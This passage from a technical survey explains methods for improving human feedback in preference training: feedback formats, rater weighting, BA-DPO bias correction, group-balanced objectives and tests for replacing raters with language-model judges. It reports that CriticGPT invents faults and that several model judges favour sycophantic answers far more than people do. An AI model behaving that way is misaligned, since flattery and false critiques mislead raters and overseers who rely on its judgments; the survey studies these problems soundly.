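The researchers agreed with the rankings no more often than expected by chance. They had removed the 24 weakest of every 32 generated pages, so the pages in each ranked pair were close in quality and choosing between them was mostly a matter of taste. An edited page, by contrast, differs from the original because a professional tried to improve it. The higher agreement on edits is therefore due partly to easier comparisons, as well as to better feedback.

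If every disagreement with the researchers were a random error, the earlier formula implies that a developer would need about 13 times as many pairs from comments as from edits to detect the same preference, but the designers produced only 2.4 times as many comments as edits in the same time. The developer would need 3.7 times as many pairs from sketches as from edits, and the designers produced 2.8 times as many, so the faster pace of sketching made up for much of its lower agreement with the researchers.

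Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to train the model that writes the pages. Sketches gave the best result, followed by edits. Training on comments or rankings left the model no better than before, or slightly worse. The reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other models, and judges preferred one of those models' pages to GPT-5's.

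The judges were the same six researchers, who made only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models. The result also depends on how well a model can act on a comment. A model that could make a label larger might be unable to "improve the information hierarchy". Even so, the experiment is good evidence that more ratings do not necessarily make up for an uninformative question. Letting people run programs before voting also puts more effort into each judgment.

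#### Help from a model

A language model can also point out possible faults in a response before a person rates it. Models such as CriticGPT also report faults that don't exist, so the benefit depends on whether the rater checks each critique.

According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, it was unclear how practical and scalable such assistance would be. One safeguard would be to mix in deliberately wrong critiques and count how often raters accept them. This would take up rating time but would show how much raters still judge for themselves.

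### Correcting for raters during training

#### Weighting by expertise

*Scalable Oversight* instead proposes changing the Bradley–Terry model to allow for how reliable a rater's feedback is likely to be. A simple formula of this kind multiplies the reward gap by a number a for each rater k:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ chooses } A) = \sigma\big(a_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

With a reward gap of 2, an expert with an a of 1 would choose A 88% of the time, and a novice with an a of 0.25 would choose it 62% of the time. If the novice chooses B, the reward model moves towards B less than a fifth as far as it would if the expert chose B. In the workshop paper's test, reward models trained with this kind of adjustment gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy.

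The adjustment helps with people who guess, but not with people who choose the wrong answer more often than the right one. If non-experts are right only 40% of the time, *a* has to be negative for them, and the developer needs some questions with known answers to find out that the majority is wrong. For code, tests can easily supply those answers. One number per person is also too crude if, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman noted, reliability varies with the topic.

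#### Estimating bias towards a feature

Ferrara and colleagues designed BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) to remove preferences that raters share. The developer names a feature of the answers, such as length or a woman's name in the signature, and training estimates how much each rater favours it. Ordinary DPO scores a comparison by how far the policy has moved towards the chosen answer y_c and away from the rejected answer y_r:

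$$u = \beta \ln\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(y_c)}{P_{\text{reference}}(y_c)} - \beta \ln\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(y_r)}{P_{\text{reference}}(y_r)}$$

BA-DPO adds the rater's bias to this quantity:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k\, d\big)$$

Here θ_k is the bias of rater k, and d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together.

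At the start of training, when u is 0, ordinary DPO gives each comparison a weight of 0.50 in the policy update. For a rater with θ = 1, BA-DPO lowers the weight to 0.27 when a choice follows the rater's bias, because the bias already explains part of the choice, and raises it to 0.73 when a choice goes against the bias. The weight stays at 0.50 when the two answers are alike in the feature.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on the planted name biases and on MultiPref, where real raters favoured long answers:

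| Measure | Before preference training | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names, small model | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Women's names, larger model | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Names associated with Black people, small model | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Names associated with Black people, larger model | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |
| Answer length, small model | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 341 tokens |
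| Answer length, larger model | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344 tokens |

Depending on the version, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift in names and about half of the added length. With the signatures gone, a reward model used as a judge rated the answers about as highly as those from DPO. For the length bias, the larger model scored 6.1 after BA-DPO and 6.5 after DPO. The judge generally scored longer answers higher, so the drop does not prove that quality fell.

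Long answers are sometimes better, so a correction shouldn't remove all the extra length. The researchers also compared how well the small model predicted raters' choices when two answers differed greatly in length and when they didn't. After DPO, it did 13 percentage points better when the lengths differed greatly, a sign that it relied on length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to two points or less. A rival method that penalises length directly removed more of the added text, but the model then did 4 points worse when the lengths differed greatly, because it had begun to favour short answers.

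The main drawback is that someone has to name the bias in advance, and any bias that nobody names remains in the policy. Someone also has to decide how common the feature should be, because comparisons alone cannot separate a shared bias from quality. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature as common as it was before preference training, including any bias from pretraining. A developer can instead choose a target, such as an equal number of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision" and say that affected people should take part in it.

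An even split is easy to defend for names in a signature, but the right number of comments in a program is harder to determine. If most raters prefer commented code, treating that preference as a bias would return the number of comments to the base rate, even though beginners may have had good reason to want more.

The method can estimate a single bias for the whole pool of raters, which doesn't require a record of who gave each rating. This version produced nearly the same policy as one that estimated each rater's bias separately. Individual estimates are useful for finding raters with unusual leanings, but Ferrara and colleagues advise treating these estimates as personal data.

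#### Adding altered answers

Another way to reduce a surface feature's influence is to add comparisons in which the answer with that feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it, for example by inserting jargon, to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred one. They then trained their reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

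On average, the reward models' conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. People had liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so training against lists moved the models away from human preferences. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench barely changed.

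The correction itself is inexpensive because it needs no new human ratings, but a developer must first find out whether people dislike the feature, which does require ratings. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites, so some of the improvement may come from learning to recognise how it inserts jargon or vague claims, and might not carry over to answers that contain them naturally. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models.

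### Giving smaller groups more influence

#### Balancing the pool

The simplest way to correct demographic skew is to recruit more people from underrepresented groups or give more weight to those already in the pool. If a group makes up 20% of users but 10% of raters, doubling its weight restores its share. With 1,000 raters, the weighted average is then about as precise as one from 900 equally weighted raters. If only ten of the 1,000 belong to the group, each has to count twenty times, which reduces the precision to that of about 215 raters and leaves ten people representing a fifth of the users.

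Proportional representation suits questions about what the public wants. Coyne argues that a pool needs a wide range of people to discover possible harms, even if this overrepresents some groups. A person who has experienced a harm may foresee it when nobody else does. With either kind of pool, a minority can still be outvoted when a developer combines the ratings into one score.

#### Predicting more than one score

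Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how pooled ratings follow the Borda count, proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply. If everyone values reply A at 1, while 80% of people value reply B at 3 and the rest value it at −5, B wins most comparisons and has the higher average value, 1.4. A cautious developer could instead compare the scores each reply gets from its least satisfied tenth of raters, and would then choose A. However, a few careless or hostile raters could also block a good reply this way.

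In jury learning, which Coyne describes as an example of the authority role, a model predicts how each rater would judge an item. The developer then decides which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues, who invented the method, reported in 2022 that properly counting non-majority views lowered their classifier's measured performance, since no single verdict can satisfy everyone.

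Other methods are designed to identify the groups from the ratings alone. Ferrara and colleagues tested EM-DPO, one such method, on their 60 simulated raters, in three classes of 20. It put between 54 and 58 of them into a single class and took five times as many training steps as the other methods. Ferrara and colleagues used their own version of EM-DPO on a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the approach in general.

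The model predicted individual raters much better when the researchers told it which feature to look for. BA-DPO's estimates of each rater's bias correlated at 0.95 or higher with the biases planted in the simulation. The estimates predicted new votes correctly about 75% of the time, as did the true values. This accuracy would be hard to reach outside a simulation, because real people differ in many ways that nobody has listed and demographic labels predict little about their ratings.

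#### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also change the goal of training, from a low average loss over everyone to a low loss for the group that the policy fits worst:

$$\min_{\text{policy}}\; \max_{g}\; \big(\text{average loss on the ratings of group } g\big)$$

In the earlier example, a minority supplied a tenth of the ratings. Answer A was preferred by 60% of the majority, and answer B by 95% of the minority. At β = 0.1, a model with ordinary training produced A 86% of the time. Training with the worst-group goal sets the reward gap to zero, so the model produces each answer half the time. Members of the minority then receive the answer they prefer 50% of the time instead of 18%, while the rate for the majority falls from 57% to 50%.

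That trade-off may be worthwhile when the minority has a real preference, but the formula treats noise the same way. If 90% of one group choose A and another group clicks at random, the worst-group goal again sets the gap to zero, and the random clicks cancel out a preference that nearly every careful rater shares. Developers therefore need to check the quality of the ratings before using this method.

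The method also does little to reduce biases that every group shares. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, a version called Group-DRO removed 4–8% of the shift towards women's names, which all three classes of raters favoured. It removed 11–18% of the shift towards names associated with Black people, where one class leaned the other way. Both reductions were small, and judged quality stayed about the same.

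### Replacing raters with language models

Using a language model as the judge avoids fatigue and costs far less, but a developer needs some way to decide when the swap is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and asks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that rater if the data clearly support:

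$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues set the margin ε, which allows for the higher cost of human work, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. Because of this margin, a model can pass while agreeing with the group less well than the people it replaces.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one version of the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, which contains comparisons of chatbot conversations and so is the closest of the ten to the data used in RLHF. It had only three experts and about two ratings per item, which made passing difficult, so the failures do not prove that the models were poor judges.

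#### A later test

The first test requires the same people to rate every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. The largest acceptable loss is:

$$\text{allowed loss} = 0.1 \times (1 - \text{agreement between people})$$

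When chance-corrected agreement between people is 0.90, the test allows replacing a rater to lower it by only 0.01. When agreement is 0.20, the test allows a drop of 0.08, or 40% of the original agreement. The test is therefore most lenient on subjective questions, where people agree least. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2.

One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The number rose to 95 when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by dataset, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasion or loneliness.

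The correct labels were known for one set of images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on these images, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when questions have right answers that people usually know.

#### Passing without representing everyone

A model scores better on both tests when it agrees with the group. Calderon and colleagues proved that, under their test for choices between categories, the best possible judge always gives the majority's answer. That is sensible if the minority made mistakes, but such a judge never represents a minority view.

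Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, no matter how faithfully it reproduced the smaller group's views. The researchers recommend testing a judge against each group separately when it is supposed to represent them all.

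On DICES, a set of safety ratings from Google researchers, four models passed this test when the pool included all raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latino raters.

Failing this test means the data did not clearly support replacement, which can happen because of disagreement with the group or too little data. All three failed in the same group, which may reflect real disagreement, but they were tested against the same people's ratings, so a chance pattern in those ratings could have affected all three results. Testing each group separately also requires at least three ratings per item from every group, which few preference datasets have.

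#### Biases that come with the judge

Testing whether a model agrees with human raters misses the errors they share, and the model can add errors of its own. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The models differed most from people on length and vagueness. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer who replaced human raters with these three would have made sycophancy worse. A model's odd preferences also affect every comparison it judges, not just the small share that one human rater would handle.

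In Constitutional AI, a model rates answers against principles the designers chose. Coyne notes that the model's interpretation of a word such as "harmful" comes from its training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a more representative group chooses the principles. This gives the public a say and costs much less than collecting millions of human ratings, but the model still interprets the principles in each case.
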